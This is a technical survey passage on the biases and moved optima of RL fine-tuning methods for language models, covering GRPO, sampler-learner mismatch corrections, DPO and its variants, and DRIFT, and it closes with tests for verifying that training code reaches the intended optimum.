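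The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues remove both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO. They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B with mathematics problems. Answers lengthened under both as the reward rose, but only under GRPO did they keep lengthening after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter. The loss therefore caused some of the growth in length that researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning.

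The length bias is also older than GRPO. The published objective of PPO, which GRPO descends from, has no division by response length. Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, so checking only the formula would have missed it.

*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias, because its objective, rewritten as a contrast between right and wrong answers, weights each question by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on that question. The algebra is correct, but the gradient of the plain success rate has the same factor when written in this form. Dr. GRPO does optimise the average success rate, so the disagreement is about whether that is the right objective.

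### The number of samples changes the objective

The group size can change what training optimises, but developers usually choose it to balance noise against computation. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, compares groups of 4 to 128 answers under a fixed budget of 1,024 samples and finds that an intermediate size works best.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, explains this with MaxRL, a method that averages the log-probability gradients of the right answers only. With N samples per prompt, its expected gradient is exactly that of

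pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N,

where pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With one sample, this is the success rate. As N grows, it approaches log p plus a constant, which gives far more weight to hard prompts. Zheng also proves that if a method scales the gradients of right answers by any function of the number of successes, the weight on a prompt is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1.

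A similar calculation works for GRPO, whose weight on a prompt is the average within-group standard deviation divided by p(1 − p). The table compares the weights on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time and one it solves half the time.

| Answers per prompt | Mean subtraction only | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 1 | 3.4 | 23.7 |
| No limit | 1 | 5.0 | 50 |

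GRPO's difficulty bias is absent in groups of two and grows with group size. It is weaker in small groups because they rarely contain both right and wrong answers. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that a group has no variation with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of a right answer and G is the group size. For eight answers at p = 0.01, this is 92%. A developer who halves the group size to save computation therefore also shifts effort away from hard prompts. That may be an improvement, since Zheng argues that the best weighting depends on the evaluation metric and the noise, so moving closer to log p does not always help.

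### Answers from another copy of the model

Most training systems run two programs. An inference engine optimised for speed generates the answers, and a trainer computes the gradients. Let μ be the engine's policy (the sampler) and π the trainer's policy (the learner). The two policies can differ because the engine has older weights, stores numbers with less precision (quantisation), or adds the same numbers in a different order from the trainer.

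A change of measure corrects for the difference exactly. It multiplies the contribution of each answer by

π(y)/μ(y) = Π_t π(y_t | earlier text) / μ(y_t | earlier text).

As with any such correction, μ must be positive wherever π is. Sampling settings that never draw unlikely tokens break this condition.

The product is extremely noisy for long answers. If each token's ratio has a standard deviation of about 3% (a variance of 0.001), the average squared weight over 4,096 tokens is 1.001^4096, or about 60. Sixty weighted answers then give roughly as much information as one answer sampled from the learner.

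Developers therefore usually weight each token only by its own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) justifies this as a first-order approximation. It writes the ratios as 1 + δ_t, multiplies them together, and drops every product of two or more δ's, which leaves 1 + Σδ_t. If 4,096 tokens each have a ratio of 1.0001, the exact weight is 1.51 and the approximation is 1.41. In the earlier case of 200 tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each, the exact weight is about 17,000 and the approximation is 11.

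Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the token ratio corrects the choice of the next token, but not how often the text before it occurs or how the sampler completes the answer after it. Suppose that after a first token A the learner finishes correctly 60% of the time but a quantised sampler only 45%, and that after B both finish correctly 50% of the time. The token-level update is based on the sampler's completions, so it favours B, although A is better for the learner.

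### Error bounds that grow with length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the difference between the true gain in reward and the gain that the token-level objective predicts. The bounds depend on the length T and on the largest KL divergence between sampler and learner at any token, here 0.0001. With T = 4,096 and rewards between 0 and 1, they are:

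| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Divergence of earlier text | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Divergence of whole answers (0.01) | T | 8.2 |
| The same, with measured total variation | T | 4.1 |

These are worst cases, and real errors are probably much smaller. But even the last bound guarantees an improvement only when the predicted gain exceeds 4.1, and no policy can gain more than 1.

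Leaving the few tokens where the two models disagree most out of the loss does not help, because the bounds depend on the models themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues instead discard a whole answer if any token exceeds a threshold. This changes the target by giving long answers less weight, whether they are right or wrong. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, training keeps 96% of 400-token answers but only 66% of 4,096-token ones.

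### When clipping is harmless

PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping the ratio ρ between the new policy's probability and the old one's. They use the smaller of ρA, where A is the advantage, and the same product with ρ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping in their analysis. This is reasonable because the clipped objective is never above the unclipped one and the two are equal when every ratio is 1, so a policy that maximises the unclipped objective built from its own samples also maximises the clipped one.

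The argument also applies when the sampler uses old weights, as long as it receives new ones from time to time. Once the learner's weights stop changing, the next update gives the sampler the same weights. Using old weights therefore doesn't change the stationary policy, although training may never reach it.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on stale samples without importance weights still converges to the best answer if the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes a choice among finitely many answers with positive average rewards, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Between updates of the sampler, the learner moves towards the sampler's distribution reweighted by reward, which is a different path to the same optimum. From a poor starting policy, this path can be much faster than training on fresh samples.

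A quantised sampler never fully matches the learner, because copying the learner's weights into it reproduces the rounding error. If the code computes ρ from the sampler's probabilities, some ratios therefore never settle at 1. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.7, so ρ is 1.4, and let ε be 0.2. Clipping removes the token's gradient in a right answer but not in a wrong one, so the token can lose probability but not gain it. When ρ is below 0.8, the token can gain probability but not lose it. Both effects pull the learner towards the sampler, which then moves away again at the next copy.

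### Drift towards a sampler that keeps moving

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that a permanent mismatch between the sampler and the policy moves the policy even when every answer has the same reward. The log-probability gradients average to zero when the two models match, but a mismatch makes them average to a push towards the sampler, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift.

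A small numerical error can move the optimum further when the KL penalty is weaker. In one example, answers A and B both have a reward of 1, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the sampler's log-odds for A are always 0.1 below the learner's. With no penalty and no baseline, A's probability falls towards zero even though the rewards are equal. An exact KL penalty stops the fall, but A's log-odds settle roughly 0.1/β below the reference, so its probability is 0.450 at β = 0.5 and less than 0.0001 at β = 0.01.

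Subtracting the group mean would remove the drift in this example, where each answer is a single choice, but it does not remove the drift in longer answers. Halfway through a promising answer, the expected advantage is positive, so the drift pulls the learner towards the sampler. After a mistake, the expected advantage is negative, so the drift pushes the learner away from the sampler.

Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts the sampler's average log-probability gradient at each token. This cancels the drift without multiplying by a noisy ratio. The exact optimum still moves, because the remaining term is the covariance of reward and gradient under the sampler rather than the learner. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, β = 0.5 and the same offset of 0.1, A's probability would settle at 0.897 instead of 0.881.

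### How large the mismatch is

With identical weights, the two programs usually assign similar probabilities to each token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference, but differences of up to 1.0 in extreme cases. One program can therefore give a token a probability near 1 when the other gives it a probability near 0.

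Yu and colleagues found that the disagreement in an ordinary dense model looked like rounding error. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, had far more extreme cases, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different subnetworks. In one such model after training, a few extreme tokens made the variance bound for exact token-level weights more than twenty times the bound for no correction.

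Developers therefore cap large ratios or drop the tokens that have them, which brings back some bias. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. On all three of their mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports experiments in which capping and dropping sometimes only postponed a collapse.

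Another option is to make the trainer reuse the subnetworks that the sampler chose. Zheng and colleagues note that this changes the target, because the policy being trained no longer chooses its own subnetworks. In their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method was unnecessary when each batch of answers was used for only one update. When they split batches into several updates, training needed both this method and clipping to stay stable.

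### Which correction suits which mismatch

In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments with a small model, training with PPO's clipping did not collapse when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but it did with an 8-bit sampler. This fits the argument about stationary policies. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an 8-bit floating-point sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler instead used 8-bit integers and a 4-bit cache of earlier tokens, score centering reached 30%, capped importance weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%. They chose such severe settings as a substitute for long runs with a milder mismatch, but it is untested whether the results also apply to those runs.

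Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to measuring a shift in the optimum. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on an arithmetic game and computed the KL divergence between each resulting policy and the policies from matched sampling. A distance of 1 in the table is the typical divergence between two matched runs. The matched runs reached 46.5% accuracy.

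| Correction | Distance, quantised | Accuracy, quantised | Distance, stale | Accuracy, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Token weights, capped at 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

The quantisation error stayed roughly constant during training, so a fixed correction was enough. The stale sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, and the gap between it and the trained model grew with every update. On a larger model, the token weights stopped working at step 11, when the effective number of samples fell below half the actual number. Updating the sampler's weights at that point prevented later collapses.

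PPO failed with a stale sampler in these runs, contrary to Marek and Ryabinin's result. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to the policy they used in the denominator of the ratio. It was the learner from just before each batch, so the clipping did not account for how far the learner had moved from the sampler.

These corrections are all meant to optimise the trainer's policy, but users receive answers from an inference engine. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that the inference policy should be improved instead. If the two policies always differ, they cannot both match the intended optimum exactly, so a developer should measure reward and divergence with the software and numerical precision that will be used to serve users.

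## Replacing reinforcement learning with a loss on fixed data

Policy gradient methods need fresh answers throughout training, and much of their bias comes from producing those answers with less compute. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on a fixed set of human comparisons, with no separate reward model and a loss like that of an ordinary classifier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from the intended objective, so the two have the same optimum if several assumptions hold.

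### Deriving the loss

1. The optimum for one prompt is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which they choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
3. Substitute the first formula into the second. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. The probability of choosing A becomes σ(β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B))).
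4. Put the trainable policy π in place of π* and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. If the rater chose y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward. DPO fits this reward to the comparisons the way the usual method fits a reward model, but the fitted policy is already optimal for its implicit reward.

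In the two-answer example, the rewards are 1 and 0, so raters choose A 73.1% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1. At β = 0.5, this makes A's log-odds 2 higher than under the reference, so A's probability is 0.881 with the even reference and 0.451 with the (0.1, 0.9) reference, as intended.

The choice model in step 2 sets the scale of the reward. If the true reward gap is 1 but careful raters choose A 88.1% of the time, DPO fits a gap of 2 and gives A a probability of 0.982. Under this choice model, no reward function can fit cyclic preferences, where most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model trained on the same comparisons has both problems.

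Step 4 adds three more assumptions, about coverage, the amount of data and the model class. Coverage matters because the loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of answers that raters compared. Suppose no comparison includes a third answer, C. With an even reference, every policy that makes A 7.39 times as likely as B minimises the loss, including one that produces C 99% of the time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that controlling such ratios does not keep the probability of any single answer close to the reference's. The comparisons determine the whole policy only if they link every answer to every other, directly or through a chain. No dataset does this for all possible texts, so DPO relies on the network to generalise sensibly to answers that nobody compared.

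The data must also show how often raters prefer each answer. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, so the recorded frequency is 0% or 100%, whatever the true frequency is. A network has to pool similar pairs to estimate frequencies in between.

Finally, the optimum must be realizable. If it is, and the other assumptions hold, it does not matter how often each pair appears in the data.

### Near-certain preferences

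According to *Preference as Reward*, Azar and co-authors argued in 2023 that DPO overfits at the expense of the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. They studied a family of objectives that replace the reward with a function Ψ of the probability that raters prefer one answer to another. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the optimum for this family as the reference policy times exp(average Ψ/β), normalised, where the average is over the competing answers.

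DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so if every rater chooses A, the optimum never produces B, however large β is. Azar and co-authors proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses Ψ(p) = p instead. Its loss is the squared difference between the increase in the chosen answer's log-odds and a fixed target of 1/(2β). The table gives A's optimal probability when the reference gives A and B equal probability.

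| Raters who choose A | Implied reward gap | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 0.881 | 0.550 | 0.614 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.9999 | 0.715 | 0.727 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.731 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

A flexible enough model can reach the result in the last row without unanimous raters. If each pair has only one judgment, the model can keep lowering the loss by pushing the probability of every rejected answer towards zero.

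An unrestricted reward model would also assign infinite reward gaps to such data. In practice, limited capacity and early stopping keep its rewards finite, and the reinforcement learning stage then trains the policy on them with the full KL penalty. DPO has no such stage, so whatever limits the fit to the data must also limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that DPO overfitted in a small synthetic test by Azar and co-authors and that IPO avoided the problem. IPO also does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but its optimum differs from that of the original problem even when the data are plentiful and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, as the first row shows. IPO suits a developer who wants to maximise how often raters prefer the model's answers, but it would be wrong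 to report it as a way to solve the original problem with less compute.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what DPO finds when the optimum is not realizable. They prove that it picks the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by a sum of KL divergences over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The weights matter only when the model cannot match every pair, in which case they determine which pairs it gets wrong.

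Their example has three answers, relabelled here so that A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, but the calculation also works at β = 0.5. Each DPO row below assumes unlimited, accurate data.

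| Policy | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, only B against C | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.570 |
| DPO, only A against B | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.287 |
| DPO, only A against C | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 1.461 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.622 | 0.113 | 0.265 | 1.254 |
| Best policy in the class | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 1.461 |

When nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO correctly learns that B is better than C. It can only fit this preference by making θ negative, which reduces the probability of A, the best answer, to almost zero. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.899. Reinforcement learning with the true reward could not cause this drop. Staying at the reference policy has no penalty, so any policy that beats the reference under J must have at least the reference's average reward.

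Adding a few comparisons of the other pairs would barely change the result, so covering every pair is not enough to prevent the reversal. The reversal does depend on a lopsided dataset, though. If developers sampled the pairs from this reference, each pair would appear equally often and DPO would rank A first, but its policy would still fall well short of the best one. Public datasets often contain answers from other models, and nobody chooses the pair frequencies to suit a particular model's limitations.

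Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. A penalty limits these numbers to reward changes that would leave the best policy in the class unchanged, to a good approximation when β is large. The numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The comparison does not show how much of DPO's shortfall came from the limits of the model class.

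### Which method wins under which misspecification

A reward model can also be too limited, and DPO may then have the advantage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge both methods by J with the true reward.

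| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match, otherwise either can win |

The reward and policy classes match here if the reward model can represent the same set of rewards that the policy can represent implicitly. Both methods then fit the same reward, and the best policy for that reward is the one DPO found. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves a related equivalence for reward models that are sums of the policy's log-probabilities. This result leaves the reference policy out of the reward, so it must assume that the unrestricted solutions are realizable.

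Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy. It can beat both methods when the classes match and neither is adequate. It does not always help when only the policy class is too limited, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient follow that of J.

They tested these predictions on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. Online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The experiments are small, but they change one factor at a time, which comparisons of complete training recipes rarely do.

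With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if both classes are adequate. A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas a policy that writes one token at a time must also account for the value of each unfinished answer. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features, while the optimal policy depends on nearly all of them. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most about √(k log d/n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. The DPO bound shrinks faster as n grows, so these bounds favour RLHF only when n is below roughly d²/(k log d), which is about a million comparisons for d = 10,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants.

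*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* similarly explains a gap between offline and online training by arguing that a simple reward is easier to learn than the policy that is optimal for it. The experiments used the same loss, comparisons and starting network for the policy and the reward model. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time, according to a GPT-4o judge. Online DPO, with new samples ranked by the reward model, reached 56.1%. A second pass over the original data reached only 52.2%, so extra training on that data did not account for the gap.

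### A reference that strongly favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. From the formula for the optimum, its log-odds for the preferred answer are

reference log-odds + reward gap/β.

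The condition therefore fails when the reference log-odds are at or below −(reward gap)/β.

Suppose the reference log-odds are −3, the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.5. The log-odds at the optimum are −3 + 2 = −1, so the optimal policy still prefers the rejected answer. With only these two answers available, the values of J are:

| Log-odds of the preferred answer | Its probability | J |
|---|---|---|
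| −3 (reference) | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.132 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.099 |

The intended objective is highest when the log-odds are −1. Raising them to 1, where the model clearly agrees with the raters, gives a lower value than not training the model.

DPO reaches the same optimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the better answer 73.1% of the time, and DPO's average loss is lowest when β × (log-odds + 3) = 1, so the log-odds are again −1. The intended optimum itself ranks the answers wrongly, so replacing DPO with perfect reinforcement learning would not help. A developer who dislikes this ranking can lower β below 1/3, choose a better reference or change the objective.

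Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their proof uses two versions of the loss. To show equivalence when the condition holds, they use the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which give DPO a finite optimum. To show that equivalence fails otherwise, they treat the preferred answer as the winner of every comparison, so raising its log-odds always lowers the loss. That step doesn't use the condition and would work equally well for a reference with log-odds of +3, so it shows the effect of one-sided labels for any reference. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever answer the optimum prefers.

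Their practical concern is still valid. DPO's loss rewards only improvement relative to the reference, although people often describe DPO as training a model to prefer what humans prefer. A model can therefore lower the loss on every pair and still rank many of them wrongly. The same is true of IPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss misranks any pair whose reference log-odds are below −1/(2β). In the example, that threshold is −1, and IPO would stop at log-odds of −2.

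The gradient also weakens as DPO corrects a pair. It is proportional to σ(−β × (log-odds − reference log-odds)), which starts at 0.5 and, in the example, falls to 0.18 by the time the model gives both answers equal probability. With one-sided labels, the loss would eventually push the log-odds past zero, but a training run of ordinary length may stop well before that.

Yang and colleagues found that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, the optimum misranked 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term, (reward gap)/β, averaged only 0.20. For a pair with reference log-odds one standard deviation below zero, the gradient weight would fall to 0.009 by the time the model gave both responses equal probability.

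The 45.5% figure is hard to interpret, partly because the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so some of the spread probably reflects length instead of quality. The average reward gap is also only 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would agree with the label just 50.5% of the time at that gap, so the reward scores are probably on a different scale from the one the theory assumes.

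The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the intended objective for ranking the preferred answer higher, which becomes an extra margin in the DPO loss. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The gap was wider when the reference had first been trained on rejected answers from a fifth of the data. CPO then had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, another test of responses to user requests, against 17.2% for DPO. These results support CPO as a way to recover from a bad reference, but it does this by deliberately moving the optimum. The printed margin also contains the reciprocal of the reference probability of each whole answer, which would be enormous for ordinary text, so the code presumably normalises it.

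### Fitting the optimum from the other side

Preference losses suit data from human raters. When a program can score answers, developers can also avoid repeated sampling by reversing the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum. Mu and colleagues' DRIFT method does this for conversations where a model gets several attempts at a problem.

Maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π, π*), which is an average over answers from the current policy and so needs new answers as the policy changes. The reversed divergence, KL(π*, π), is an average over answers from π*, which stays fixed. Its only term that depends on π is −E_π*[log π(y)]. A change of measure turns this into an average over the reference:

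loss = −E_ref[ w(y) log π(y) ], where w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Developers can therefore sample from the reference once, weight each answer and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the two-answer example with the even reference, A has a weight of 1.76 and B a weight of 0.24. The loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.5 × 1.76, or 0.881 before rounding, which is the intended optimum. (This differs from the accidental reversal of the penalty with k3, which moves the optimum even for an unrestricted policy.)

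As with the earlier two-policy class, the two orders of the KL divergence can have different minimisers if the model cannot represent the optimum. Suppose the optimum is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and 3 and variance 1, but the model can represent only a single normal. Minimising KL(π*, π) matches the mean and variance of the mixture, which gives N(0, 10). The variance of 10 is the sum of 1 from within each peak and 9 from the spread of the two means. Minimising KL(π, π*) gives a distribution close to N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1).

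| Fitted policy | KL(π, π*), the intended order | KL(π*, π), the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| N(3, 1) | 0.69 | 8.31 |

Neither policy approximates the optimum well. The broad one produces 25% of its samples between −1 and 1, where the optimum produces only 2%. For a language model, these samples could be incoherent blends of two good answers. The narrow one omits half of the good answers, but it does better on the intended objective, so a developer who chooses the broad one for its variety is using a different criterion. The earlier guarantee for policies close to the optimum does not apply, because no single normal distribution is close to this mixture.

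DRIFT makes two further approximations. The first is to estimate Z from a few samples per prompt. Mu and colleagues use β = 0.1, so an answer with reward 1 has about 22,000 times the weight of one with reward 0. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the exact optimum for a single attempt solves it 99.6% of the time. But a batch of eight samples contains a correct answer only 7.7% of the time. In the remaining batches, all the rewards are equal, so all the weights are 1 and the model imitates the reference. Averaged over many such problems, about 7.7% of the weighted data would be correct.

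The other approximation is to train only on the last attempt in each conversation. The exact loss would apply the same weight to every attempt, including the wrong ones before a success. Mu and colleagues state that leaving out the earlier attempts biases the gradient, but in their comparison on a mathematics test, the approximation gave higher accuracy and smoother training than the exact weighting.

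DRIFT was compared with UFO, an online reinforcement learning method, on six mathematics and general reasoning tests. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct.

| Model | Before training | Supervised, five turns | UFO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.4% | 54.9% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% |

DRIFT matched online training while taking little more GPU time than supervised fine-tuning, which is a strong reason to use it for short tasks with a reliable checker. Its main limitation is that it can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the samples collected from the reference. Mu and colleagues also drew a second set of samples from a partly trained model, which gave a modest further gain.

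## Tests for a moved optimum

A derivation applies to the loss as written, but the training code may implement a different one. Even when the code is correct, training can stop far from the optimum. Four kinds of test help find these problems.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small exact problems | A few answers with known rewards | Where the code's optimum is, and which wrong objective it fits | Faults that arise only in large models |
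| Limiting cases | Rewards chosen so that the optimum is known in advance | A wrong reference, β or penalty | Faults specific to the real reward |
| Constancy test | Rewards and log-probabilities for several answers per prompt | That a large model is not at the optimum | Answers that nobody sampled |
| Bounds on Z | Many samples, including an exact one from the optimum for the upper bound | How far a large model is from the optimum | The reason for the distance |

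Small problems and limiting cases show which optimum the training code leads to. The constancy test and the bounds on Z only measure how far a trained model is from the intended optimum, and a large distance could mean either that the optimum moved or that training stopped too early.

### Problems small enough to solve exactly

One test is to run the loss function from the real training code on a problem with a handful of answers until the policy stops changing, then compare the result with π*. The comparison should use the policy rather than the objective value, which can change little even when the policy moves noticeably. In the two-answer example with the even reference, the reversed penalty gives A a probability of 0.809 instead of 0.881, but this lowers J only from 0.717 to 0.706.

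It also helps to measure the distance to the optimum of a suspected alternative objective, as Tang and Munos did for the reversed penalty. A run that levels off short of π* may have too high a learning rate or too few samples, but if its distance to the alternative optimum keeps falling, the run has the wrong target.

Taking more samples separates noise from bias. The squared error of an estimated gradient is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of samples, so only the variance part shrinks as the number of samples grows. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the penalty's gradient at the optimum of the two-answer example, where the correct value is 0.210.

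| Samples per update | Correct gradient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.331 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.193 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.173 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.171 |

With 10 samples, a developer could mistake k3's error for noise, but by 1,000 samples the error has stopped falling. On a problem this small, the developer can also remove the noise by running every possible answer through the code and weighting each gradient by the answer's probability.

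One test problem is not enough, because different faults can give the same result. In this example, GRPO with groups of two gives A a probability of exactly 0.809, as the reversed penalty does. When the reward gap is reduced from 1 to 0.1, GRPO still gives 0.809 because it normalises the reward, while the reversed penalty gives 0.550, which matches the intended optimum to three decimal places. A test with a small gap therefore detects the fault in GRPO but not the reversed penalty.

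| Feature of the test problem | Fault that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Uneven reference probabilities | An uncorrected change of reference |
| Both small and large reward gaps | Normalised rewards |
| Two or more tokens, with more uncertainty after some first tokens | Missing penalties on later tokens |
| Answers of different lengths | Division by length and per-token bonuses |
| Finished samples that depend on the starting noise | Initial value function bias |

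The binary-sequence models of Shah and colleagues are convenient for text of several tokens because their exact gradients are known. For diffusion models, Gaussian data and a linear or quadratic reward give exact answers. This test should compare variances as well as means, because the reused score estimate in Efficient Adjoint Matching kept the right mean in the Gaussian example but halved the variance.

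Passing a test on a small problem rules out errors in the loss, but not errors that come from scale. In a small problem, the policy can usually represent the optimum, the sampler and learner usually match, and a few hundred samples cover every answer.

### Limiting cases

Some rewards have an optimum that needs no calculation. If the reward is zero, or the same for every answer, the optimum is the reference. And for any distribution p that is zero wherever the reference is zero, the reward

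r(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y))

has p as its optimum, because π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = p(y).

Training should start away from the reference in these tests, because otherwise code with no penalty would pass the zero-reward test by leaving the policy unchanged. In the next table, the reference is uniform, β is 0.5 and every run starts with A's probability at 0.8. The last column uses p = (0.9, 0.1). Each entry is A's final probability under exact training.

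| Version | Reward 0 for both | Reward 1 for both | Reward for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Penalty twice as strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 |
| Reversed penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.822 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.947 |
| Sampler's log-odds 0.1 too low, no baseline | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.913 |

A zero reward catches only the missing penalty here, but it would also catch a wrong reference, or a method like Efficient Adjoint Matching whose update changes the pretrained model even when the reward is zero. The constant reward of 1 reveals the mismatched sampler because the drift is proportional to the reward. Only the reward for p detects a penalty with the wrong strength or direction.

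The reward for p also works on large models if p is another language model. The developer knows p's log-probabilities, so the average of log(π/p) over samples from the trained policy estimates the remaining divergence without requiring Z. This training amounts to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the same connection in *GVPO++* to turn their reward-based method into a distillation method.

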